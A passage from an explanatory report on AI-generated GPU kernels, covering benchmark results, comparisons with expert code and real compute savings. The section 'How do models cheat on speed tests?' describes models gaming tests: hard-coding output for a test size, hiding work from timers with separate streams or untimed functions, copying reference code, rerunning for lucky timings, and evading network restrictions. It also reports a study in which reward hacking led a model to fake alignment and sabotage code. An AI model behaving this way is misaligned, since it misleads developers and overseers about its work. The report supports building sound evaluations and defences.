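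The figure of 0.88 may somewhat understate the models' skill. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the TF32 baseline penalises models that leave matrix products to cuBLAS, although they consider this realistic. In one Level 2 task, a matrix product is followed by four small steps. GPT-5.5 fused the small steps, and its version ran at 0.21 times the baseline's speed. The team estimates that the product takes about 0.8 milliseconds and the other steps 0.15, so poor fusion is unlikely to explain a nearly fivefold slowdown. More plausibly, the product ran in full FP32 while the baseline used TF32. If so, part of the fall to 0.88 reflects whether the model enabled TF32, which has little to do with its skill at writing kernels.

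A further test in BF16 mostly avoids this problem, because PyTorch uses the tensor cores for BF16 by default. GPT-5.5's average speedup was 0.90 at Level 1, 1.63 at Level 2 and 1.12 at Level 3. Fusion also helps more in BF16, because the matrix product takes less time and memory access makes up more of the total. But only 84.5% of its Level 2 solutions were correct, compared with 99% in the main test. The baseline was ordinary PyTorch without torch.compile, so the result shows that a model can beat unfused code without feedback, but a compiler that fuses operations would be harder to beat.

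### What long searches achieve

Engineers who want a fast kernel now usually let agents test and revise it many times. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) introduced an NVIDIA benchmark for this kind of work. It has 235 problems taken from 124 real AI models, most with 16 different array sizes, to be solved on the B200, a Blackwell-generation chip. Many problems require fused operations or 8-bit and 4-bit number formats, for which existing libraries often have no kernel that uses the chip's newest features.

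SOL stands for "speed of light", NVIDIA's term for the shortest time the chip could possibly take. A tool called SOLAR estimates this limit by applying the roofline rule to a perfectly fused version of the code. Each kernel then gets a score:

score = (baseline time − limit) / ((kernel time − limit) + (baseline time − limit))

Suppose the limit is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100. A kernel that also takes 100 scores 0.5, one that takes 75 scores 0.67, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. NVIDIA uses this score because speedup alone is a poor guide to how much faster a kernel could still get. Among solutions written by NVIDIA's agents, speedup over the PyTorch reference had almost no correlation with distance from the limit (0.10). A kernel could be ten times faster than the reference and still take more than ten times as long as the limit.

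The baseline in this formula is the fastest valid PyTorch code that NVIDIA's agents found for each problem. Each problem comes with PyTorch reference code that defines the correct answer and is written to be readable and portable. To get a faster baseline, NVIDIA had several agents rewrite this code over a number of rounds, using only PyTorch and standard Python packages. The baseline can call PyTorch's library kernels, but it contains no kernels written specially for the problem. NVIDIA hasn't released it.

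*CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a search on this benchmark in which a team at Amazon ran more than 1,000 agent sessions at once, all using Claude Opus 5.5. For each problem, a controlling agent read an archive of every correct kernel found so far, chose one to improve or started a new design, and gave each of the other agents a specific change to try. The archive kept slow kernels as well as fast ones, which proved useful. On one problem, a rewrite of the attention step cut the speedup from 9.7 to 1.5, but later versions built on that rewrite reached 27.4.

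By November 11, 2026, the kernels were 4.40 times as fast as the baseline on average across 209 problems, with a median speedup of 3.78. NVIDIA's site timed them with the chip's clock locked at 1,500 MHz. Amazon's B200s could run at up to 1,965 MHz, so timings on those chips would have looked better.

| Problems | Number | Speedup over baseline | Speedup at the chip's limit | Further speedup possible |
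|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 94 | 4.04 | about 10 | about 2.5 |
| Fused operations | 82 | 3.62 | about 10 | about 2.8 |
| 8-bit and 4-bit formats | 33 | 9.19 | about 38 | about 4 |

The last column divides the limit by the speedup already achieved. It probably overstates what remains, because the limit assumes perfect fusion and doesn't account for chips slowing down to control their power use or temperature. The table also shows that when the baseline is very slow, a kernel can get close to NVIDIA's perfect score of 1 while still being much slower than the limit. Amazon's kernels averaged 0.91 on the low-precision problems but were about four times slower than the estimated limit.

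Speedups varied widely by problem. The AI-written kernels ran at least 10 times as fast as the baseline on 39 problems, with a maximum of 1,062 times, but speedups stayed below 1.5 times on 21 problems, and two kernels ended slower than the baseline. The slowest ran at 0.30 times the baseline speed. On that problem, a reviewer had rejected a version that passed the automatic tests but relied on library code.

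Qu and colleagues also compared their kernels with torch.compile in its default mode and found a speedup of 11.2. On the date of that comparison, the speedup over NVIDIA's baseline was 4.47. The increase comes from Amazon's faster clock, which contributes a factor of about 1.19, and from torch.compile being about 2.11 times slower than NVIDIA's baseline. None of it comes from better kernels.

### Why 0.88 and 4.40 do not conflict

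GPT-5.5 wrote five kernels per task without any feedback on their speed. Amazon's agents, which used a newer model, could compile, test and time their code, and each could start from an earlier kernel. The tasks also differed. Many KernelBench tasks are dominated by 32-bit matrix products, for which PyTorch calls a well-tuned library. NVIDIA chose many of its problems because they need features of a new chip that libraries don't yet cover.

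In principle, the PyTorch code in KernelBench could run much faster. According to *SOLAR* (2026), which describes NVIDIA's tool, the average gap between ordinary PyTorch and the hardware limit is 4.3-fold at Level 1, 21.6-fold at Level 2 and 54.6-fold at Level 3. The gap is large for the full models in Level 3 because the calculation assumes that almost every intermediate result can stay on the chip, which may be impossible in practice. Even so, the low scores in KernelBench-Verified mostly show what models achieved without feedback, not that PyTorch was already close to the limit.

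The length of Amazon's search explains only part of its success. About 1% of the way through the run, average scores on the three groups of problems were already between 0.68 and 0.84 on Amazon's own chips (a score of 0.5 means matching the baseline). The first 2% of kernels the agents tested produced 81% of the total gain. A strong model with feedback therefore made most of the gains quickly, on problems where the baseline left a lot of room for improvement. No experiment has separated these factors by running the same model on both benchmarks with and without feedback.

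### Comparisons with expert code

Neither benchmark uses the best human code as its baseline. AI companies run their most important operations with hand-tuned specialist libraries, such as FlashAttention and the language-model serving library FlashInfer.

*ForgeKernel* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested one system against both kinds of baseline. On the 26 SOL-ExecBench problems taken from language-model serving, which Amazon's 209 don't include, ForgeKernel was 5.54 times as fast as NVIDIA's PyTorch baseline. Its average gain over expert libraries was 1.6% across 22 combinations of operation, array size and chip, and it matched or beat the libraries in 18 of them. The two sets of tasks are not identical, but the results suggest that expert code had already captured most of the improvement over PyTorch.

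The 1.6% probably understates what the system can do, because the team aimed to match the libraries in these runs. Two more runs on one attention kernel increased its lead over the expert version from 0.3% to about 15%.

Largely the same team got bigger gains in a simpler experiment. In *JustGoal*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave a general coding agent the operation, the array sizes and a goal of running 1.2 times as fast as existing code. The agent, which mostly used Claude Fable 5.1, had to build its own tests and was not allowed to look at the existing code. On a B200, its kernels beat open-source libraries on eight of ten operations, running 1.14 to 2.34 times as fast.

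The largest gain was for Gated DeltaNet, a newer alternative to standard attention. The worst result, 0.77, was for the forward pass of FlashAttention-4, the latest in a series that experts have redesigned for successive chips. AI systems seem to gain most on the kernels that experts have spent the least time optimizing. This would also explain ForgeKernel's small average gain, since many of its comparisons were with mature kernels for attention and matrix multiplication.

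Part of JustGoal's advantage also comes from producing a kernel for just one set of array sizes in each run, while a library has to work well for many. On four operations, the agent averaged 1.18 times the speed of strong existing kernels when it could handle each size separately. When one run had to cover every size in the benchmark, it averaged 0.71 times their speed. A company that runs the same model at fixed sizes all day could still benefit from specialised kernels, but it would have to write and check one for each size.

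These comparisons go out of date quickly. On the same four operations, with a separate kernel for each size and 24 hours per run, Claude Opus 4.8's kernels averaged 0.51 times the speed of the best existing ones, Opus 5's averaged 0.67 times and Fable 5.1's averaged 1.18 times. Testing only Opus 4.8 would have suggested that agents can't match the best existing kernels.

Even a fair comparison between two kernels can mislead, because a kernel runs differently inside a complete model. Zeng and colleagues describe a convolution kernel that was faster than the original when tested alone but made the whole model slower. Their test started with the data in main memory. Inside the model, the previous layer had just produced that data, so much of it was already in the chip's cache, and the new kernel's way of reading memory lost its advantage. SOL-ExecBench clears the cache before every timed run,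 which makes timings repeatable but differs from real use in the same way.

### Large speedups over unoptimised code

Anthropic regularly tests how much its models can speed up code that trains a small language model. The task covers the whole training program, not just one kernel. Three successive models achieved speedups of 16.5x, 34x and 51.9x, which is good evidence that the models are getting better at this task. Anthropic estimates that a 4x speedup takes a person four to eight hours of work.

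Speedups this large cannot carry over to a large production run. If new code does the same calculation 51.9 times as fast on the same hardware, the original ran at less than 2% of the speed the hardware allowed. Meta's Llama 3 training ran at around 40% utilisation, which leaves room for at most about a 2.5-fold speedup in the same number format. A model that turns very slow code into good code may not improve much on code that engineers have already optimised.

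Anthropic's estimate of human time is also hard to extend to the higher scores. A speedup of 51.9 is about 13 times a speedup of 4, but it wouldn't necessarily take a person 13 times as long. It could take longer, because programmers usually fix the most wasteful parts first and each further improvement tends to take more effort as the code approaches the hardware's limit, or less time, because a single discovery can multiply the speed.

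Zeng and colleagues' speedups for complete models also depend on the baseline. Their system made ten language-model workloads run, on average, 3.9 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch on an A100 and 7.0 times as fast on an H100. The H100 speedups ranged from 1.9 times for Llama-2-13B to 32.8 times for a small version of Mamba, a model design that replaces attention with a different operation. When the team compared the system's attention kernels with expert-written ones, the experts' code was faster for some workloads.

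Qu and colleagues at Amazon plan to put their kernels into a system that serves language models. They predict a smaller gain there than the 4.40 they measured on separate kernels, because serving systems already use tuned library code.

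## How do models cheat on speed tests?

Some speedups come from code that beats the test without doing the work any faster. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring method instead of doing the task. NIST, the US standards agency, says developers have to guard against it when they design training tasks, because a model can settle on an unintended solution that earns a high reward. It also happens without training, when an agent tries many versions of a program and keeps whichever scores best.

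Speed tests for kernels are especially vulnerable to cheating because the score depends on comparing outputs and timing the code, and a model can interfere with either. NVIDIA's agents often did this while writing solutions for SOL-ExecBench. Lin and colleagues rejected 589 of the agents' submissions, or 14.5%, after automatic checks and an AI judge flagged them.

| What the code did | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
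|---|---|---|
| Calculated in a smaller number format and converted the result back | 259 | 6.4% |
| Replaced the functions that measure time | 134 | 3.3% |
| Hid work from the timer in a separate queue | 100 | 2.5% |
| Stored a correct output and returned it during the timed runs | 67 | 1.6% |
| Other methods | 29 | 0.7% |

The most common method, using a smaller number format, is also the hardest to classify as cheating. It can be a sensible optimisation, and NVIDIA allows it in some cases if the result stays within tight error limits. The table covers only what the checks caught, so the true share of cheating may be higher.

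### Kernels that work only on the test inputs

The 374x speedup that KernelBench-Verified exposed came from GPT-5.5's kernel for ReLU. ReLU only changes negative numbers, and none of KernelBench's test inputs was negative, so the correct output was identical to the input. GPT-5.5's code checked whether the input had 4,096 rows and 393,216 columns, the size used in the test. If so, it returned the input unchanged. Otherwise, it called a proper ReLU kernel.

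The roofline rule shows that no real kernel could have reached this score. The table holds 1.6 billion numbers, or 6.4 gigabytes in FP32, and ReLU has to read and write all of them. At the H200's memory speed of 4.8 TB per second, that takes at least 2.7 milliseconds. For a real kernel to be 374 times as fast as PyTorch, PyTorch would have to take a full second to run ReLU, one of the simplest operations.

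Zhang and colleagues consider this cheating deliberate, because the size check matches the test exactly and the proper kernel would pass any test that used other sizes. The prompt showed the model how the test generated its inputs, and returning them unchanged was correct for every case the prompt described, but a ReLU kernel that fails on negative numbers is useless, and the model evidently had a working one available.

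This kind of cheating was rare among the kernels that passed the stricter tests. Two AI judges both flagged six of the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch, and a manual review confirmed that four were hacks. The team then removed the test inputs from the prompts and had the models rewrite those kernels, which eliminated the hacks.

Failing a wider test doesn't prove that a model cheated. In another task, GPT-5.5 made a well-known programming mistake when it calculated a variance by subtracting one large average from another to save a pass over the data. The method was accurate enough on small inputs but lost precision when the team multiplied them by three.

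A huge speedup doesn't prove cheating either. In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model that made one KernelBench task run 64 times as fast. The reference code placed N numbers on the diagonal of an N × N matrix of zeros, then multiplied that matrix by a second one with M columns. This takes about N²M multiplications, nearly all of them by zero. The model's code multiplied each row of the second matrix by the matching number, which takes only NM multiplications. The answer is the same for any ordinary input, so the speedup is real, although it reflects the reference code's inefficiency more than the model's skill with GPUs.

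Speedups on the three KernelBench tasks whose correct answer is always zero are harder to classify as cheating. A model can write code that just returns zeros and record a speedup of 30x to 200x. That code is correct for every input, so the flaw is in the task.

### Wrong outputs that pass

Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) describes a kernel that the start-up's agent wrote for the MI300X, an AMD chip. The kernel combined a matrix product, a softmax and dropout, which randomly sets some values to zero during training. Its measured speedup over PyTorch was 104x.

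On this chip, a block of threads can use at most 65,536 bytes of fast shared memory. One row of results, with 16,384 four-byte numbers, filled that space exactly. The agent also requested two small arrays, which took the total 256 bytes over the limit. The version of AMD's software that Wafer was using launched the kernel anyway, without reporting an error. The kernel read uninitialised memory, finished in 0.020 milliseconds and produced garbage output.

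The test accepted the garbage because its tolerance was too loose for softmax, whose outputs add up to 1 in each row. With 16,384 entries in a row, a typical correct value is about 0.00006, and the test allowed errors of up to 0.001, about 16 times as large. A kernel that returned only zeros would probably have passed too.

Wafer's engineers became suspicious only because the kernel's run time looked too good. The weights for the matrix product are 1.07 GB, and reading them in 0.020 milliseconds would require about 54 TB per second, far more than the 3.35 TB per second an H100's memory delivers. The kernel passed again when the engineers re-tested it by hand. It crashed only on a newer version of AMD's software, which rejects requests for too much shared memory. Wafer has since added a check that the kernel gives the same output every time.

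The agent may have miscounted its memory use, since it exceeded the limit by so little. Wafer still counts the case as reward hacking. During training, the kernel would have earned the same large reward whether or not the model intended to cheat.

A kernel can even pass without calculating anything. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update from the group behind the benchmark, lists this among the common hacks. The test code reads the new kernel's output from the same memory where the reference code stored its answer. If the kernel writes nothing there, the reference's correct answer remains, and the test finds a match.

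### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

The best-known case of cheating on kernel tests also involved a memory exploit. In February 2025 Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to turn PyTorch code into fast kernels. The company claimed performance gains of 10-100× based on its own tests, according to the Hackster article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). Outsiders who analysed the work could not confirm these gains.

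Within days, Sakana admitted the fault. In a statement partly reproduced on the Scrapbox wiki page *AI CUDA Engineer*, the company credited readers such as @main_horse with testing the kernels and finding that the system had "cheated". The system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. It could also exploit weaknesses in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana apologised, tightened its tests and promised to revise the paper and its results.

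Evolutionary search makes a flaw like this much worse. Suppose one candidate in a thousand skips the calculation and still passes. It will appear far faster than any kernel that does the calculation, so the search will keep it and build new candidates from it. The cheat can then spread through the whole population without any model intending it. Sakana's in-house tests missed this, and the correction came quickly because outsiders could run the kernels, which they can't do when a company keeps its kernels private.

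Later in 2025, Robert Lange and colleagues at Sakana published a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench. According to Zhang and colleagues, it strengthens the tests partly by having language models check the kernels, but it keeps the slow FP32 baseline. They also point out that tests with other array sizes would not catch a kernel like GPT-5.5's ReLU, which cheats at only one size.

### Work that the timer misses

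Claude Mythos Preview achieved the 51.9x speedup in Anthropic's test of training code. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports that it also found a way around the timer. The test called one function outside the timed section. Mythos Preview moved all the relevant computation into that function, leaving the timed section only to look up the result. If the computation takes ten seconds and the lookup takes a hundredth of a second, the test records a 1,000x speedup even though the whole program is no faster.

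Anthropic had not seen this hack in its evaluations before. It excluded the trials in which its checks found a problem, and people reviewed the trials with the highest scores, so the hack should not have affected the 51.9x result. The case involved a whole training program, but the same weakness exists in any kernel test where the submitted code can run before the clock starts.

A kernel can also produce a false time by using the GPU's separate queues of work, which NVIDIA calls streams. To time a kernel, a test usually places one marker in the default stream before the kernel and another after it. If the kernel sends its work to a different stream, the second marker doesn't wait for that work to finish. Li and colleagues found that their model had discovered this trick during training. The trick produced a measured speedup of 18x, although the computation was no faster. They warn that detecting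 such hacks often takes careful human inspection.

Lin and colleagues describe a subtler version that uses a CUDA graph, a recording of GPU work that a program can replay with little overhead. The agent's code tried to record a kernel, but the kernel ran in a different stream, so the recording stayed empty. The first run calculated the right answer and passed the correctness check, but each replay in the timing loop did nothing and took almost no time. Other submissions returned placeholder objects that did the calculation only when the test compared them with the correct answer, after timing had ended. Some replaced the function that reports elapsed time with their own.

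These tricks work because the test times a kernel in isolation. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) instead installs each kernel in a complete language-model server and measures how long a user waits for the first token and for each one after it. Moving work to another queue saves no time if the server still has to wait for the result.

### Copying the reference code

A model can also get a correct result at normal speed by copying the PyTorch reference instead of writing a kernel. Baronio and colleagues saw this while training Kevin. Their reward was 0.3 plus the speedup, so a copy that ran at PyTorch's speed would get 1.3 if nothing stopped it, while a genuine kernel that ran at half that speed would get 0.8. Until a model can reliably beat PyTorch, it gets a higher reward by copying. The researchers therefore added strict rules, including one that the answer must use only CUDA code.

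*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026) describes six forms of this cheating, found while training GPT-5 at Makora, a company that automates kernel writing. The simplest was to call PyTorch's own operation. Some answers defined a kernel but never called it, or put it behind a condition that was never true. Others ran a kernel and threw away its output. In the remaining two, PyTorch did the real work and the answer added a kernel with no effect, such as one that copied the result or added zero to it.

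Models cheat in so many ways that a single rule rarely stops them. If a grader only checks that the code contains a kernel, a model can include one and never call it. If the kernel must also run, the model can pass with one that adds zero. Liu and colleagues tested AutoTriton, whose training gave no reward for code without a Triton kernel. About 10% of its answers on KernelBench's Level 1 were still hacks, some of which contained kernels that the code never called.

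Copying does little harm in real use, since the program still gives the right answer at its usual speed. A good engineer would call cuBLAS for many matrix products. Copying counts as cheating here because the task is to write a new kernel, and it wastes training by rewarding a model for something it could already do.

Copying can be more deceptive when the task is to speed up training. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench Reward Hacking Results*, which revisits a test from the AI evaluator METR, points out that a model can copy the baseline model's finished weights instead of training. The result looks like a very fast training run, but the method would be useless for training anything new.

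### Lucky measurements

Because timings vary from run to run, rerunning the same code can also produce a better score. An Anthropic employee asked Claude Mythos Preview to make some code faster. According to Anthropic, the model ended the work with about 160 more experiments, rerunning identical code to get a better time. It gave most of them names such as "grind" and "finalgrind". It noted a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds but recorded one run of 7.473 microseconds as a new best.

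A result like the supposed 1.4% improvement was almost certain to turn up by chance. The lucky run was about two standard deviations faster than normal. If the noise follows a bell curve, about one run in 44 is at least that fast, so the chance of getting at least one in 160 runs is about 97%. The model's notes include the line "Pure grind — same code, lucky measurement", so it seems to have understood what it was doing.

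A search can have the same problem on a smaller scale even when no model cheats. A system that times thousands of kernels and keeps the fastest will tend to pick some whose timings were fast partly by chance. Timing the selected kernels again and reporting the median of the new runs removes most of this error.

Longer searches also give agents more chances to exploit the test. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* compares agents' scores on tests they could see with their scores on hidden tests. In 73.8% of the KernelBench optimisations, the visible score improved and the hidden one didn't. Across the study, the share of such cases rose from 26.4% after 10 steps of optimisation to 57.8% after 100. Asking the agents to criticise their own work lowered the KernelBench figure by about 17–19 percentage points in some cases.

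This 73.8% is far higher than NVIDIA's 14.5%, but the two studies count different things. NVIDIA counted submissions its checks flagged for particular exploits. The other study counts any gain that fails to carry over to the hidden tests, including gains from a kernel that an agent honestly tuned too closely to the visible tests. The 73.8% figure is therefore better evidence that visible scores become less reliable as a search goes on than of how often agents cheat.

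### Training on a score that models can cheat

Cheating during training can change how a model behaves on every later task, whereas cheating during a search spoils one result. In Dr. Kernel, Liu and colleagues tested this by training an 8-billion-parameter model with and without a check for reward hacking. They applied the check to both versions when measuring progress.

One hack relied on a PyTorch setting, on by default, that marks a model as in training. The code defined a kernel but never called it, and skipped the real calculation whenever the setting was on. To catch this, a check ran each answer with the setting on and off and recorded which Triton kernels the GPU launched. If no Triton kernel ran in either case, the answer counted as incorrect.

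Without the check, the model stopped improving after about 50 training steps. With it, the share of correct kernels that beat PyTorch kept rising for much longer. During training of the larger, 14-billion-parameter model, which also used the check, hacks fell from about 20% of answers to about 3% on Level 2. The finished model cheated in 1.7% of cases on Level 1.

Cheating can hold back learning. In Dr. Kernel's basic reward, a correct kernel earns 1 plus its speedup, with the speedup capped at 3. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a task. One cheats and appears to be 100 times as fast, one is a legitimate kernel with a speedup of 1.2, and two fail. Dr. Kernel credits each attempt with its reward minus the average of the other three, so the cheat's reward lowers the credit for the legitimate kernel.

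| Attempt | Reward without the check | Credit | Reward with the check | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheat | 4 | +3.27 | 0 | −0.73 |
| Honest kernel | 2.2 | +0.87 | 2.2 | +2.20 |
| Each failed attempt | 0 | −2.07 | 0 | −0.73 |

Without the check, training pushes the model towards cheating almost four times as strongly as towards honest work. With the check, training favours honest work instead, and the credit for the honest kernel more than doubles because the cheat no longer raises the average it is compared with.

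Baronio and colleagues, who developed Kevin, had a similar experience with a weaker model. A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 hacked the reward and failed to learn. A weak model rarely writes a fast kernel without cheating, so most of its reward may come from cheating.

The check solved only part of the problem for Dr. Kernel, because it requires just one new kernel to run, and that kernel can be trivial. The share of kernels at least 1.2 times as fast as PyTorch stopped improving after about 100 training steps because the model had settled into lazy optimisation, writing trivial kernels that passed the check. When training stops rewarding the easiest trick, a model tends to move to the next easiest one that is still rewarded.

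Tehrani and colleagues used a broader defence when they trained GPT-5. A program first checked whether the code could reach a kernel, and unreachable kernels earned no reward. A second copy of GPT-5 then looked for known and unknown kinds of cheating. The share of correct kernels rose from 43.7% to 77.0%, but the average speedup over torch.compile rose only from 0.73 to 0.81. The researchers report no run without these defences, so the results don't show how much the defences contributed.

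Models can also learn to exploit flaws in an AI monitor that is supposed to catch cheating, as some did in *Steering RL Training*, a study of reward hacking in coding tasks. In that study, penalising flagged attempts worked better than screening them out. But penalties damaged the model's coding ability more when the monitor made more mistakes, presumably because they also punished honest work.

### Does the cheating spread?

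A model that learns to cheat on a speed test might just be worse at that task, or it might become less trustworthy in general. The most direct evidence for the second possibility comes from Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). MacDiarmid and colleagues taught a model about reward hacks through prompts or invented documents, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training.

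The model learned to cheat on the tasks, as expected. It also began to behave badly in unrelated situations. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage code, including the study's own code. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chats, but it still behaved badly when it worked as an agent.

One explanation is that the model learns about itself as well as the task. If it associates cheating with being a bad assistant, rewarding it for cheating may also strengthen a bad assistant's other traits. This fits the remedies that worked. One was to prevent the cheating, and another was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that exploiting the test is acceptable. With inoculation prompting, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared.

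Inoculation prompting is less useful for stopping the cheating itself. *Steering RL Training* found that it gave only modest protection against learning to hack. The results varied widely, and performance fell somewhat. A developer who wants fast, correct kernels would still need reliable tests.

Anthropic's reports on its later models describe milder behaviour. Anthropic used an automated system to review several hundred thousand transcripts from across Claude Mythos Preview's training. In about 0.05% of training episodes, the model tried to get around network restrictions to download data that would give it a shortcut, and it succeeded in about 0.01% of episodes. The review found no clear case of deceptive or highly surprising behaviour that wasn't roughly aimed at solving the task, and no sign of unexpected coherent goals.

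There are signs that a model can hide its interest in the score. In a few episodes, measurements of a model's internal activity suggested that it was considering how a grader would judge its work, although its written reasoning didn't mention this. In one of these episodes, it was considering how to keep the grader from noticing certain actions. Anthropic says that the unwanted actions it found in monitored use of Mythos 5.1, a later model, were aimed at completing the user's task and occurred in fewer than 0.01% of completions.

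These findings are compatible with the 2025 study. MacDiarmid and colleagues deliberately let a model learn to cheat to see what followed, while a developer preparing a model for release tries to catch cheating early. The low rates may therefore reflect successful prevention. Other AI models did much of the reviewing, however, and may have missed rare or well-hidden behaviour.

All of this evidence on wider behaviour comes from general coding or agent work, which kernel tasks resemble in some respects. Brittle tests also occur outside GPU code. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,968 tasks in which agents work through a command line. Leading models could hack 323 of them, or 16%, when given only the task description.

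The pressure to cheat may be stronger in kernel work, however. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* found that 73.8% of kernel optimisations improved only the visible score, compared with 46.8% on ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm problems. An ordinary coding task often ends when the program passes its tests, so an honest solution can earn full marks. But a speed score can nearly always go higher, and honest gains become harder to find as a kernel approaches the chip's limits. *EvilGenie* (2025), a test of reward hacking in programming, found much more cheating on ambiguous problems, some of which a model could hardly pass without altering the tests or hard-coding the answers. Demanding more speed from a kernel already near those limits may have a similar effect.

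The roofline rule gives a minimum running time that no legitimate kernel can beat. Most coding tasks have no comparable limit. Checking against this minimum can't catch every cheat, but it would have exposed both the 374x and the 104x kernels without any knowledge of how they worked.

Neither the Dr. Kernel study nor the other work on training models to write kernels measured how the models behaved outside kernel tasks. Researchers could test this with fairly little effort by giving the two 8-billion-parameter versions, trained with and without the check, tests like those MacDiarmid and colleagues used. If the version trained without the check behaved worse, a faulty kernel benchmark would be a safety problem as well as a source of inflated speedups.

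## How much compute has AI-written code saved in real training and serving?

In 2025, Google reported that AI-written code had cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%, the clearest published saving on a leading model's training. Companies report much larger gains in serving (running finished models for users). Meta, for example, says that AI-written kernels raised one advertising model's throughput, the amount of work it finishes per second, by more than 60%. Serving probably does have more room for improvement, because companies run many models that nobody has fully tuned. But some of the largest claims also rely on comparisons with weak or unnamed baselines.

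### Why a 23% faster kernel saved 1% of a training run

According to Google DeepMind, the 1% saving came from AlphaEvolve's new tiling rule, which made one of Gemini's matrix multiplication kernels 23% faster. The two figures are related by Amdahl's law, a formula for the overall speedup when only part of a job gets faster.

Suppose a job takes one unit of time and a kernel accounts for a share p of it, so everything else takes 1 − p. If the kernel becomes s times as fast, its part shrinks to p/s:

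new time = (1 − p) + p/s

time saved = p × (1 − 1/s)

A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast saves 18.7% of its own running time (1 − 1/1.23). If that saving is 1% of the whole run's time, the kernel originally took about 5.3% of the run (0.01/0.187). Eliminating the kernel's running time entirely would therefore save about 5.3% of the run.

This estimate is rough, because 1% is a round number. A saving of 0.5% would put the kernel's share at 2.7%, and a saving of 1.5% would put it at 8%. The formula also assumes that the chip does nothing else while the kernel runs. If the kernel overlaps with other work, such as sending data over the network, its share of the run could be larger than the formula gives.

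The share is as low as 5.3% probably because Gemini's training uses several matrix kernels and AlphaEvolve tuned only one. Matrix products as a whole make up nearly all of a neural network's arithmetic. The law limits what any one kernel can save, but the savings from different kernels add up. If every kernel in a run became 1.23 times as fast, and the chips never waited for anything else, the run would be 18.7% shorter.

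A saving of 1% is still worth having at this scale. It would shorten the earlier example of a 29-day run on 10,000 H100s by seven hours, saving about 70,000 GPU-hours, or about $210,000 at $3 per GPU-hour. Utilisation would rise from 40% to 40.4%.

AlphaEvolve also made an implementation of FlashAttention up to 32.5% faster. Google DeepMind presents this as a source of future savings and doesn't report that it shortened a training run. If attention took 10% of a run's time, speeding it up by a factor of 1.325 would shorten the run by about 2.5%.

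### Google's other savings

AlphaEvolve's broadest reported saving came from a simple rule for better assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, rather than from a kernel. A system called Borg makes these assignments, and poor ones waste capacity, for example when a machine has idle processors but too little free memory to accept another job. By May 2025 the rule had been in production for more than a year and was recovering an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide compute.

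The 0.7% and the 1% can't be added together, because the 0.7% is a share of all Google's computing and the 1% is a share of Gemini's training. Outsiders don't know how much of Google's computing goes to training Gemini, but if it were a tenth, cutting it by 1% would free 0.1% of the total, a seventh of what the scheduling rule recovers.

In December 2025, Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025), in *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, repeated the same three figures: 23%, 1% and 0.7%. In May 2026, Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve as a core part of its infrastructure but gave no new figure for Gemini's training time or for compute recovered across the company. The new results mostly concerned other resources:

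| What AlphaEvolve improved | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Rules for what to keep in a cache | Two days of work instead of months |
| Spanner, Google's database | 20% less data written to storage for each byte requested |
| Compiler optimisation | Software takes up nearly 9% less storage |
| Design of Google's next AI chips (TPUs) | In regular use, no figure given |

Google's customers reported larger gains. Klarna, a payments company, doubled the training speed of one of its largest Transformer models. Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software, made both training and running models that predict the forces between atoms roughly four times faster. By Amdahl's law, doubling the speed of a whole job requires changes to parts that took at least half of its time, and a fourfold speedup requires changes to parts that took at least three quarters.

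Gains that large suggest that the original code was tuned much less than Gemini's, although Google doesn't describe the baseline in either case. Klarna's model also improved in quality, so AlphaEvolve probably changed what the code computes as well as how fast it runs. Some of that gain may therefore count as algorithmic progress.

### Meta's advertising models

Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026) describes an agent of the same name that runs in production and searches through hundreds of versions of a kernel. Its kernels raised the inference throughput of Andromeda, an advertising model, by more than 60% on NVIDIA GPUs. The baseline was strong because it already used torch.compile and vendor libraries. On MTIA, Meta's own AI chip, the agent's kernels raised training throughput for another advertising model by more than 25%, but Meta doesn't name the baseline for that result.

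A 60% rise in throughput cuts the chip time per request by 37.5% (1 − 1/1.6). The code that KernelEvolve replaced must therefore have taken at least 37.5% of Andromeda's running time, about seven times the share taken by the kernel that AlphaEvolve tuned. A 25% rise in training throughput shortens a run by 20%.

These savings apply to individual models. *KernelEvolve* (2025), the research paper on the system, says that Meta's advertising systems often use more than 1,500 distinct models in data centres that draw hundreds of megawatts. Amdahl's law applies to a fleet of chips as well as to a program, so speeding up one model can free no more than the share of chips that model uses. If Andromeda used 5% of the fleet, making it 60% faster would free about 1.9% of the chips.

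The same paper reports speedups of up to 17 times over PyTorch for single production tasks. The 60% gain for a complete model is much better evidence of compute saved than these speedups, because a kernel that took 5% of a model's time and became 17 times as fast would save only 4.7% of the total.

KernelEvolve may also help by supplying kernels that Meta would otherwise lack. Meta's ad-ranking models use more than 200 operations to prepare data. If its MTIA chips have no kernel for one of these operations, Meta may have to run that step on separate servers. In one production model that had to respond in under 100 milliseconds, this added 10–20 milliseconds of network delay. Even a merely adequate kernel could remove the delay and the need for the extra servers.

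Writing such kernels by hand doesn't scale well. According to the paper, each version takes two to eight weeks of expert work for each type of chip. Meta says KernelEvolve does the job in hours. That speed makes it practical to tune kernels that each use only a small share of compute, and the savings could add up.

### From faster kernels to faster serving

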